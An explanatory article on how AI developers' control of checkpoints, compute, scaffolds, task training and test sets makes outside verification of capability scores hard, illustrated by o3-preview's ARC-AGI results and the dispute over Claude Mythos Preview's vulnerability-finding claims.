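# Access asymmetry between AI developers and outside researchers in settling what models can do

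## What a capability score depends on, and who controls it

Access asymmetry in AI evaluation is the difference between what a developer can do with its own model and what anyone else can do with it. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can test versions of a model that nobody outside can run, use more computing power on each question, train the model further for one kind of task, and run it with private software. University researchers, government institutes and customers who want to check the company's published score usually have a different version of the model, less money and other software. If they get a lower score, it is hard to tell whether the company's claim is wrong or their own test was inadequate.

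### Basic terms

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to continue a text. Training sets the weights, and a *checkpoint* is one saved version of them. Developers save many checkpoints and sell a few, and two with the same name can behave differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used the newer one, the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

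Most outsiders use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their program send text to the company's computers and receive the model's reply. With *open-weight models*, by contrast, anyone can download the weights, run the model and train it further.

Models read and write text in *tokens*, each about three quarters of an English word. The *inference budget* is the amount of computation a model may use to answer, which evaluators count in tokens, attempts or dollars. A *scaffold* is the software around the model that supplies tools such as a command line, manages the model's memory, and organises its attempts and selects among them. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, which changes its weights.

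A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions, and the score is the percentage a model gets right. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems, and a model's fix counts if the program then passes a set of automated tests.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, a better scaffold, a larger budget or fine-tuning. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that weak elicitation hides abilities a model has, while adjusting too much to the test items inflates the result. As a starting point, it advises tuning the setup on 70 to 80% of the items and reporting results only from the rest.

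### Five inputs

It helps to write a score as a function:

score = f(checkpoint, inference budget, scaffold, task training, test tasks)

Here, the scaffold includes prompts and sampling settings, the latter of which control how randomly the model chooses words. The test tasks include the scoring rule. Training a model for a task technically produces a new checkpoint, but it counts as a separate factor here because a developer may report a score from a model with that training and sell one without it.

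Chance also affects a capability score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, tested one open-weight model on GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and sampling settings and got averages from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, the score of a model whose true accuracy is 77% has a standard error of about three points, so chance alone could explain that spread.

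Other differences are too large to be due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moves the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model. The token budget matters a great deal on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. When McFadyen and colleagues raised it from 1 million to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, six models gained 11.7 points on average, though the test used only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models. When they nearly doubled an already large budget on SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software tasks, the gain was 0.3 points.

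Scores on the same benchmark can come from different sets of tasks. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of trouble with its test infrastructure. McFadyen and colleagues used at most 100 tasks from each of their main benchmarks and warn readers not to compare their absolute scores with published ones.

Outside researchers can lose control of even the checkpoint without notice. Several companies may host the same open-weight model, and Epoch AI found hosts that cut answers short or returned empty ones. One host never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B scored the same at all three reasoning levels. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that scores on one benchmark differ by 23 percentage points between its own API format and the standard one.

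### Who controls which input

The table shows each party's usual position. A *holdout set* (last row) is a set of test tasks that the benchmark's owner keeps from the developer so that nobody can prepare a model for them.

| Input | Developer | Ordinary API user | Academic group | Benchmark's owner | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Any saved version, released or not | Versions on sale, while they remain on sale | The same, plus open-weight models on its own machines | Versions on sale, unless the developer offers more | Versions on sale; sometimes an unreleased one, by agreement |
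| Inference budget | Whatever the company will spare | What the user can pay, within the API's limits | Grant money | Its own funds, or the developer's | Public funds, often with little time |
| Scaffold | Private or public | Public or home-made | Public or home-made | Its own, where it runs the test itself | Public or home-made |
| Task training | Full control | Only what the company sells | Open-weight models, up to the size its hardware allows | None on closed models | Closed models only by agreement |
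| Test tasks | Public tasks and private ones; chooses what to report | Public tasks | Public tasks and any it writes | Full control, including a holdout set | Public tasks and its own private ones |

Only the developer can freely set the factors in the first four rows. A benchmark's owner has the one thing the developer may lack. A government institute can negotiate for the rest, but the terms may be restrictive. For example, AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

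Two of the rows, the budget and task training, depend largely on computing power, and companies own most of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts industry's share of the total at 40% in 2019 and 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. Frontier developers hold only part of industry's share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably had under half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips.

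Universities work on a smaller scale. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Published work is consistent with this. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examines 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 11.7% used nine or more. The median capacity that year was 1,248 trillion operations per second, the rated speed of four Nvidia A100s, a chip one generation older than the H100. About half of the 2025 papers left out the chip or the count, so these figures describe only the rest. Papers with industry authors reported more capacity.

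The models are split even more unevenly between industry and universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry, five from collaborations between industry and universities, and one from a university alone. The list is hand-picked and not exhaustive. Developers offered 45 of the 95 through an API and released 80 without their training code, so outsiders have little way to find out what training a model had for a given task.

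A university group that is short of GPUs can still test a closed model, because the model runs on the company's machines, but the group pays by the token. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues allowed each model 30 million tokens per attempt and ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, a maximum of 30 billion tokens for one model on one benchmark. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, that maximum would cost $30,000. The shortage of GPUs becomes the obstacle when a group wants to fine-tune a large open-weight model or run one itself.

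### Why a gap has no single cause

Suppose a developer reports 60% on a benchmark of 200 tasks and a university group measures 35%. The developer ran an internal checkpoint, trained it on problems similar to the benchmark's, allowed 10 million tokens per task, used a private scaffold, and left out 20 tasks that its test machines could not run. The university group ran the commercially available checkpoint on all 200 tasks, with no extra training, 1 million tokens per task, and a public scaffold.

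The effect of one difference, the choice of tasks, can be calculated within limits. The developer's model solved 108 of 180 tasks. If it had failed all 20 missing tasks, its score would be 54%; if it had solved them all, 64%. The choice of tasks therefore cannot explain the gap, and the other differences must account for 19 to 29 points. The effects of the other four cannot be limited in this way. Each might account for all of the remainder or none of it, and one might favour the outsider and hide part of another's effect. An outsider also could not distinguish these effects from a scoring error at the company.

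Now suppose the developer lends the group its internal, specially trained checkpoint, and the group runs it on the same 180 tasks. The score rises to 42%, and 18 points remain between the budget and the scaffold. With the private scaffold as well, the group could fill in this grid:

| | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Public scaffold | 42% | 45% |
| Private scaffold | 48% | 60% |

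The larger budget adds 3 points with the public scaffold and 12 with the private one. Switching to the private scaffold adds 6 points at the small budget and 15 at the large one. Changed one at a time from the group's setup, the budget and scaffold add a total of 9 points, half of the 18-point gap. The other half appears only when both change together. This could happen if the public scaffold lost track of earlier work and wasted the extra tokens. The share of the gap due to the budget therefore depends on which scaffold is used. Five inputs with two settings each give 32 combinations, and at the outset the developer and the group had measured one each.

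McFadyen and colleagues ran three successive versions of Anthropic's Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series in one scaffold, with the same prompts, budgets and tasks, so that differences in results between versions come from the models. They acknowledge that a common scaffold may fail to bring out what a particular model can do.

An outsider who wants to match a developer's setup must first know what it was. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results and checked them for the minimum settings needed to rerun each test, such as the token limit and the sampling temperature. At least one such setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had reports from both the developer and someone else. The outsiders' reports gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average,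 and the developers' gave none. The database draws on leaderboards and automatic converters, so some of the missing settings may be in documents it did not include, but a reader would still have to find them elsewhere. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of the 181 groups.

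On GPQA, however, Epoch AI found that most developers' reported scores were close to those from its own runs, and concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. GPQA's multiple-choice questions need no tools and little scaffolding, so fewer of the five inputs can differ. The result is therefore good evidence about developers' honesty on a simple test, but much weaker evidence about their scores on long tasks with tools.

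### Three things an outsider may want

*Reproducing* a run means getting the reported result again with the same model and setup. This requires all five inputs, plus records. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep the model version, the host, the exact version of the test code, the prompts, the settings and the full logs. The checkpoint must also stay available after its successor comes out, and some checkpoints are never released to the public, such as the version of OpenAI's o3 that made headlines for its results on the ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024. In the same guide, the network tells evaluators to check that their early results roughly agree with the developer's published scores, and to investigate if they do not. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty host, but it is circular, because it uses the claim under test to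 decide whether the test is working. The sociologist Harry Collins named this problem the experimenter's regress.

Another aim is to reach the same level with whatever checkpoint, scaffold and budget the outsider can get. If the university group in the example built its own scaffold and got 60% from the model on sale, it would have shown that customers can get that level of performance, which is what many of them want to know, but not that the developer's original run went as described. A failed attempt would be even weaker evidence, since a more skilled or better-funded group might have succeeded.

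Checking one output is the least demanding aim. A mathematician can go through a proof, and a programmer can run a repaired program, without any access to the model that produced it. This requires none of the five inputs, only the output and someone able to judge it. But the correctness of a proof doesn't show whether the model found it on the first attempt or the thousandth, or whether a person steered it there.

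## The o3 result on ARC-AGI

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a set of unpublished puzzles, with 1,024 attempts at each. OpenAI put o3 on sale four months later, and the best complete result for that version on the same puzzles was 53%. ARC Prize, an outside organization, ran both tests and published the number of attempts and tokens for the first, so outsiders know more about this gap than about most. They still cannot tell how much of the gap each change caused, because OpenAI had changed the checkpoint, the inference budget and the task training together.

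### ARC-AGI-1 and its semi-private set

ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of 1,000 puzzles that the computer scientist François Chollet made by hand to measure intelligence in people and machines. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. Melanie Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) puts average human accuracy at about 85%, an estimate based on some of the easier puzzles. Language models scored much lower, with GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024.

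Anyone can download 400 training puzzles and 400 evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, holds back the other 200. Half of these are fully private and are used in ARC Prize's competition, where entrants submit a program that runs on the competition's servers without internet access. A closed model such as o3 cannot take that test because it runs only on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI would receive the puzzles. ARC Prize tests such models on the remaining 100, the *semi-private* set, which it sends to companies' APIs but does not publish.

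Results on the public puzzles can overstate a system's ability. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program that won the 2020 competition scored 39% on the public evaluation puzzles and 17% on the semi-private ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored 21% and 14%. Part of the drop is because the public puzzles are somewhat easier.

### The December 2024 test

The main record of the test is ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize supplied the puzzles and ran the preview model, now known as o3-preview. OpenAI chose the two settings, 6 and 1,024 samples (complete attempts) per puzzle. The last column below gives the average number of tokens per sample, calculated by dividing the total tokens by the number of puzzles times the number of samples per puzzle.

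| Puzzle set | Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 100 | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 55,800 |
| Semi-private | 100 | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 55,700 |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,300 |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,200 |

ARC Prize describes the larger budget as 172 times the smaller. On the semi-private set, samples averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs, while the number of samples rose from 6 to 1,024, a factor of 171. Almost all the extra computing therefore went into more attempts, not longer ones. The figure of 172 does not fit the public set, where samples in the larger run were half as long and total tokens rose only 86-fold. ARC Prize does not explain the discrepancy.

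The time per semi-private puzzle rose from 1.3 minutes to 13.8, about elevenfold, so OpenAI must have run many of the attempts at the same time. An outsider would need a great deal of computing power at once, as well as the money, to repeat the run at that speed.

The system also needs a way to choose among its 1,024 answers, since it gets only two guesses. Mitchell understood that it returned the most common answer, though ARC Prize's report does not describe the method. Voting would explain why more attempts helped. Suppose a model gets a puzzle right 30% of the time and its errors are spread over many different answers. Six attempts will all be wrong about 12% of the time, but in 1,024 attempts the right answer will almost certainly be the most common. Extra votes would not help on a puzzle where the model keeps making the same mistake.

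Outsiders disagreed about what else the system contained. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning while another model evaluated them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI whom Mitchell quotes, thought a single language model writing out its reasoning could produce the same results. A private scaffold would have contributed to the results under Chollet's account, whereas Lambert's would involve hardly any scaffold beyond the sampling.

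OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, which is 300 puzzles, and gave no further details. ARC Prize noted that it had not tested a version without this training and so could not tell how much the training contributed. That note was still in its report after it revised its prices a year later. OpenAI staff said at the time that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had not fine-tuned the final checkpoint for ARC-AGI. If so, OpenAI may have had no otherwise identical model trained without the puzzles to lend ARC Prize, and making one would have meant repeating part of the training.

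ARC Prize's rules allowed the training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a later competition, describes the training puzzles as a way to learn the format and the basic concepts behind the tasks. Mitchell objects to training on such puzzles in general. She values ARC because a solver should not need training on this kind of puzzle, and she was disappointed that the winning programs of the 2024 competition also relied on it.

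o3-preview's training on ARC-AGI puzzles weakens comparisons with models that had no such training. It differed from GPT-4o in its design, its training puzzles and its budget, and ARC Prize did not vary these separately. The result therefore does not establish Chollet's claim that o3's lead over the GPT series "proves that architecture is everything".

The test gives good evidence against the simplest suspicion, that o3-preview had memorised the public evaluation puzzles. Its score was lower on the semi-private set than on the public set by 7 points with the small compute budget and 4 points with the large budget, whereas the 2020 winner's score was 22 points lower. ARC Prize also published the prompt and the model's attempts from the high-compute test, so anyone can look for signs of memorisation or work out what the unsolved puzzles have in common.

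### What the test cost

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so the model never had a price. ARC Prize estimated the cost of running it by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the per-token price of another OpenAI model, and has twice changed which model's price it uses.

Simon Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* gives the original estimate for the smaller public run as $6,677, or about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, about $600 per million, because Knoop thought that model was the closer comparison. The estimate for the larger semi-private run rose from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per puzzle, according to Gülen's *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (2025). *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced ARC Prize's second benchmark, also uses o1-pro's price in its figure of $200 per puzzle for the smaller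 run. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million.

| Run | At $60 per million tokens | At $600 | At $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 6 samples | $2,010 | $20,100 | $2,680 |
| Semi-private, 1,024 samples | $342,000 | $3,420,000 | $456,000 |
| Public, 6 samples | $6,660 | $66,600 | $8,880 |
| Public, 1,024 samples | $570,000 | $5,700,000 | $760,000 |

ARC Prize seems to have missed one row when it made the last change. Its table still lists $66,772 for the smaller public run, which is about $600 per million tokens. At $80 per million, the run would cost $8,880, or $22 per puzzle instead of the published $167. With the published figure, the public run appears to have cost 25 times as much as the semi-private one, although it used only 3.3 times as many tokens.

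Even the original price could mislead readers. Willison multiplied $6,677 by 172 and estimated that the larger public run cost about $1.15 million. That is twice what the token count implies, because the factor of 172 does not apply to the public set.

The choice of token price also affected whether the result qualified for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which had a $10,000 cost limit. The run that scored 75.7% was well within the limit at $60 or $80 per million tokens, but cost twice the limit at $600. At $80, the larger run cost about $453,000 more than the smaller one and scored 11.8 points higher. That is roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle, compared with the $5 or so per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

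### The released model

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed it was not the model from December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports a new test on the same semi-private set. Customers could set the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At medium it returned answers to 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the missing seven as wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored only 60%. With 100 puzzles, each score has a standard error of four or five points, which is too small to explain a drop from 75.7% to 53%.

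At high effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. Most of the other requests timed out or got no response. The model was right on 82% of the 37, or about 30 puzzles. Its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30%, if it had failed the 63 missing puzzles, to 93%, if it had solved them. That range includes both December scores and both complete April scores.

The 82% is unrepresentative because the puzzles that were answered were the easier ones. ARC Prize found that earlier answers were more often right, and that models at lower settings tended to fail the puzzles that went unanswered. The scores of OpenAI's smaller o4-mini model also suggest this. At high effort it was right on 89% of the 29 puzzles it answered, apparently better than o3, but at medium effort it scored 42% to o3's 53%. ARC Prize left the high-effort results off its leaderboard and expected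 wider testing to lower them.

OpenAI confirmed several differences between the two models. The one about size comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

| | o3-preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Never released | A different, smaller model |
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Computing per puzzle | Up to 1,024 samples | Less than the preview could use |
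| Training on ARC-AGI-1 | 75% of the public training set | None directly, though some indirect exposure is likely |
| Product tuning | Not described | Fine-tuned for chat and other products |

According to the April post, OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could suggest that the training included test puzzles. The December report specifies 75% of the public training set. Mitchell also limits it to that set and gives the number as 300 of 400 puzzles.

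Of the five inputs to a score, the checkpoint, budget and task training all changed between the preview and the released o3. The scaffold may have changed too, since ARC Prize ran the released model with its own public software and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how the preview handled its samples. Only the puzzles were certainly the same. A customer who got 53% from the released o3 had no reason to doubt the preview's 75.7% but no way to check it. The customer did have good reason not to rely on a preview's score to predict how the product would perform.

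The retest also included ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. In December Chollet had guessed that o3 might score below 30% on it even with a large budget. The released o3 scored under 3% at both low and medium effort.

### Later models at the same level

In December 2025 ARC Prize tested GPT-5.2 Pro, a model that OpenAI sold through its API, and verified a score of 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per puzzle. In an announcement quoted by Willison, ARC Prize compared this with about $4,500 per puzzle for o3-preview and described a 390-fold gain in efficiency. The size of the gain depends on the proxy price used for o3-preview. Under the earlier estimates, it would have been about 290-fold at $60 per million tokens and 2,900-fold at $600.

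Comparing token counts avoids the proxy. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $168 per million output tokens, so $11.64 would buy at most 69,000 tokens, little more than o3-preview used for one of its 1,024 samples.

GPT-5.2 Pro, a commercially available model, matched o3-preview's level only a year later, at a cost of about $1,200 for the whole semi-private set. People who had doubted that language models could do this well on ARC-AGI-1 were wrong.

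The evidence that o3-preview itself performed as reported is still the December test. This is better evidence than a company's own announcement, because ARC Prize held the semi-private puzzles. But nobody else has repeated the test, and what ARC Prize knew about the model's training came from OpenAI.

How much the 300 training puzzles contributed to the score is also unknown. Measuring this would require testing the same model trained without them, again with six samples per puzzle, and only OpenAI could have produced that model. The released o3 is a poor substitute because it was also smaller and used less compute. A high score from a later model doesn't show how the training affected an earlier one.

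### ARC-AGI in late 2026

ARC-AGI-1 can no longer distinguish the best models. In ARC Prize's *Results*, which run to 20 November 2026, ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are tied at 98.5%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, scored 87.5% in August, the same as o3-preview with 1,024 samples. ARC-AGI-2 is nearly as saturated, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scoring 95.8%.

These scores come from semi-private sets, which ARC Prize sends to the companies and acknowledges may leak over time. The competition avoids that risk because its private puzzles never leave ARC Prize's control. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set in 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. All the winning programs are open source and run offline. Leaked puzzles therefore cannot explain the general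 rise in scores, though they might still raise a particular company's result.

Strong results no longer require a large company's hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, using four Nvidia L4 GPUs for twelve hours. Frieder compressed an open-source model with 176 billion parameters to fit this hardware. Several copies of the model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another checks their solutions. Frieder attributes the score to the combination of many design, inference and training choices. Unlike o3-preview, this system has a public account of how it works.

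ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of interactive games without instructions. The score depends partly on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%.

Some of this rise came from a change in the test software. In July OpenAI disputed its GPT-5.6 model's low scores in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's software had neither kept the model's reasoning between steps nor used OpenAI's method for compacting long conversations. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first.

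ARC Prize then ran its own test and reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with the version that uses the developer's own memory features. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The standard version compares models under the same conditions, while the other measures what a model can do with its developer's tools. The two versions can rank models differently. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard software, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%.

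In this dispute, ARC Prize's low score for the model reflected the test setup more than the model's limits, and OpenAI knew which settings to change. OpenAI offered those settings through its API, so ARC Prize could check the claim, but it had no such way to check claims about o3-preview's training. ARC Prize still could not read the reasoning that the software carried from one step to the next.

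### The rules of ARC Prize Verified

ARC Prize announced a formal programme, ARC Prize Verified, in November 2025. It said that developers' own scores are often not comparable because they use different puzzles and prompts. Only results on ARC Prize's hidden puzzles count as verified. Five AI companies fund the work on ARC-AGI-3, but under the rules donors have no say in what ARC Prize tests, how it tests, or when it publishes. A panel of academics, including Mitchell, reviews the methods but not each result.

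ARC Prize's current policy limits the main leaderboard to publicly available models. A commercial API must bring in more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with that many customers has less reason to tune a model to one benchmark. Each test is a single run and may cost at most $10,000 at retail prices. Companies must agree not to retain the puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1 and 2, models answer without tools such as a Python interpreter. ARC Prize must disclose when it omits a reasoning level because too many requests failed, as happened with o3 at high effort.

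Outside teams can have a system verified if they publish everything needed to run it. ARC Prize compares the system's scores on the public and semi-private puzzles and accepts a result only if the two are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. o3-preview's two results had gaps of 7 and 4 points, so both would have passed the ARC-AGI-1 check.

The run that scored 87.5% would break the cost rule at any of the three prices. But ARC Prize has not kept strictly to that rule. Its tests of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each, though the policy still sets a limit of $10,000.

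Under the policy, ARC Prize may test an unreleased model and must publish the result within 30 days of the model's public release. The policy sets no deadline for a version that the company never releases, a gap that matters for models like o3-preview.

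## The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, a withheld model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and held it back from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. About 50 organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Most of them make or run widely used software, and Anthropic wanted them to fix flaws in it before similar models became common. Everyone else had to judge the model from Anthropic's reports, from what the organisations with access published, and from tests on other models.

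The dispute was over Mythos Preview's ability to find *vulnerabilities* (flaws in a program that an attacker could use) and to build *exploits* (working attacks that use those flaws). Anthropic reported large gains in both. Outside tests soon supported the claim about exploits. The evidence about finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret, because few people ran Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget.

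### What Anthropic published

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the technical account in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, gave the model a short prompt to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code and run the program to check suspected flaws. They had each copy of the model focus on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then read the reports and filtered out those that were wrong or unimportant.

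In one comparison, the models tried to build exploits for Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, though this counts successful attempts, not different vulnerabilities. In another comparison, each model had one try at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and Anthropic graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, full control of the program's execution, on ten targets.

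Both comparisons gave the old and new models the same tasks, so they are better evidence than a list of discoveries, but the discoveries got more attention. Anthropic announced thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The two that outsiders discussed most were a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 17-year-old flaw in another, FreeBSD.

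Software makers had repaired fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities by then, and details of the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic published *hashes* of its reports on some of them. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and altering the document changes the code. When Anthropic later releases a report, readers can compute its hash and confirm that the company had exactly that report in April. The hash doesn't show whether the vulnerability is real or how many attempts the model needed.

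### The missing denominators

To interpret a count of vulnerabilities, a reader needs to know how many runs it took, how many reports were wrong, and how many vulnerabilities the model missed. Carlini and colleagues gave the number of runs in some cases. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but, as they point out, nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

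They could not say how many vulnerabilities the model missed, since nobody knows how many undiscovered ones a program contains. They had chosen undiscovered vulnerabilities because a model can't have memorised those from its training data. In a test on known vulnerabilities, the tester can count the misses, but a success may be due to memory.

The most serious omission from Anthropic's announcement was the number of false alarms. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie, compares the announcement to a "highlight reel" and asks how often the model flagged sound code. A model that reports 110 flaws, of which 100 are real, saves its users a lot of work. If the same 100 were among 10,000 reports, checking them all might take more time than the discoveries were worth. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a much more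 hostile commentary, complains that the model's 244-page safety document had no false-alarm rate either.

Anthropic's April figures came from 198 reports that outside contractors had reviewed. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them and came within one level of it in 98%. Schneier and Lie found this impressive but incomplete, because they wanted the rate for the model's unfiltered output. Anthropic had sent the contractors only reports that passed its own triage.

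However, software can sometimes do the filtering. Many of Anthropic's targets had memory errors, which a standard tool can detect while the program runs. Carlini and colleagues had earlier used Opus 4.6 to send Mozilla 112 reports of this kind, and all 112 were real. Where such a tool exists, the model's mistakes use computing time, but nobody has to read them. There is usually no such automatic check for errors in a program's logic.

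On 22 May Anthropic supplied part of the missing information. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202.

| Result of the review | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
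| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| False alarm | 165 | 9.4% |

About one report in eleven was a false alarm, far fewer than critics had feared. But the model's severity ratings were much less accurate than in April, when Anthropic projected over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities if the 89% agreement on severity held for the remaining findings. In the larger sample, only 62.4% of the findings rated high or critical deserved either rating, an easier standard than exact agreement. Anthropic accordingly lowered its estimate of high or critical vulnerabilities from 6,202 to nearly 3,900.

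The May figures still cover only the candidates left after filtering, and reviewers had not checked most of those. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) counts 21,119 candidates that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed. If Anthropic sent out the most convincing reports first, the rest may contain more false alarms.

### Tests on other models

People without access to Mythos Preview could try other models on the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had described. If cheap models found them too, Mythos Preview would be less exceptional than it seemed. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, reports the best-known test of this kind. Fort is founder and chief scientist of AISLE, whose system finds and repairs vulnerabilities using models from various developers. He concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model,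 and AISLE benefits if customers believe this. Schneier and Lie cited AISLE's test in their essay, which does not mention that Schneier reportedly advises the company.

AISLE isolated the function (a short unit of a program) that contained each flaw, explained the function's role, and asked eight models, most of them small or cheap, to assess it. The models had no tools, and each gave a single reply. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 120B fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, even though the prompt hinted at what to consider. Another open-weight model, Qwen3 32B, called the OpenBSD code robust.

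After Fort published these results, a reader named Chase Brower found that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD code. AISLE then gave seven of the models both the unrepaired and the repaired code.

| Model | Runs that flagged the flawed code | Runs that flagged the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
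| gpt-oss 20B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

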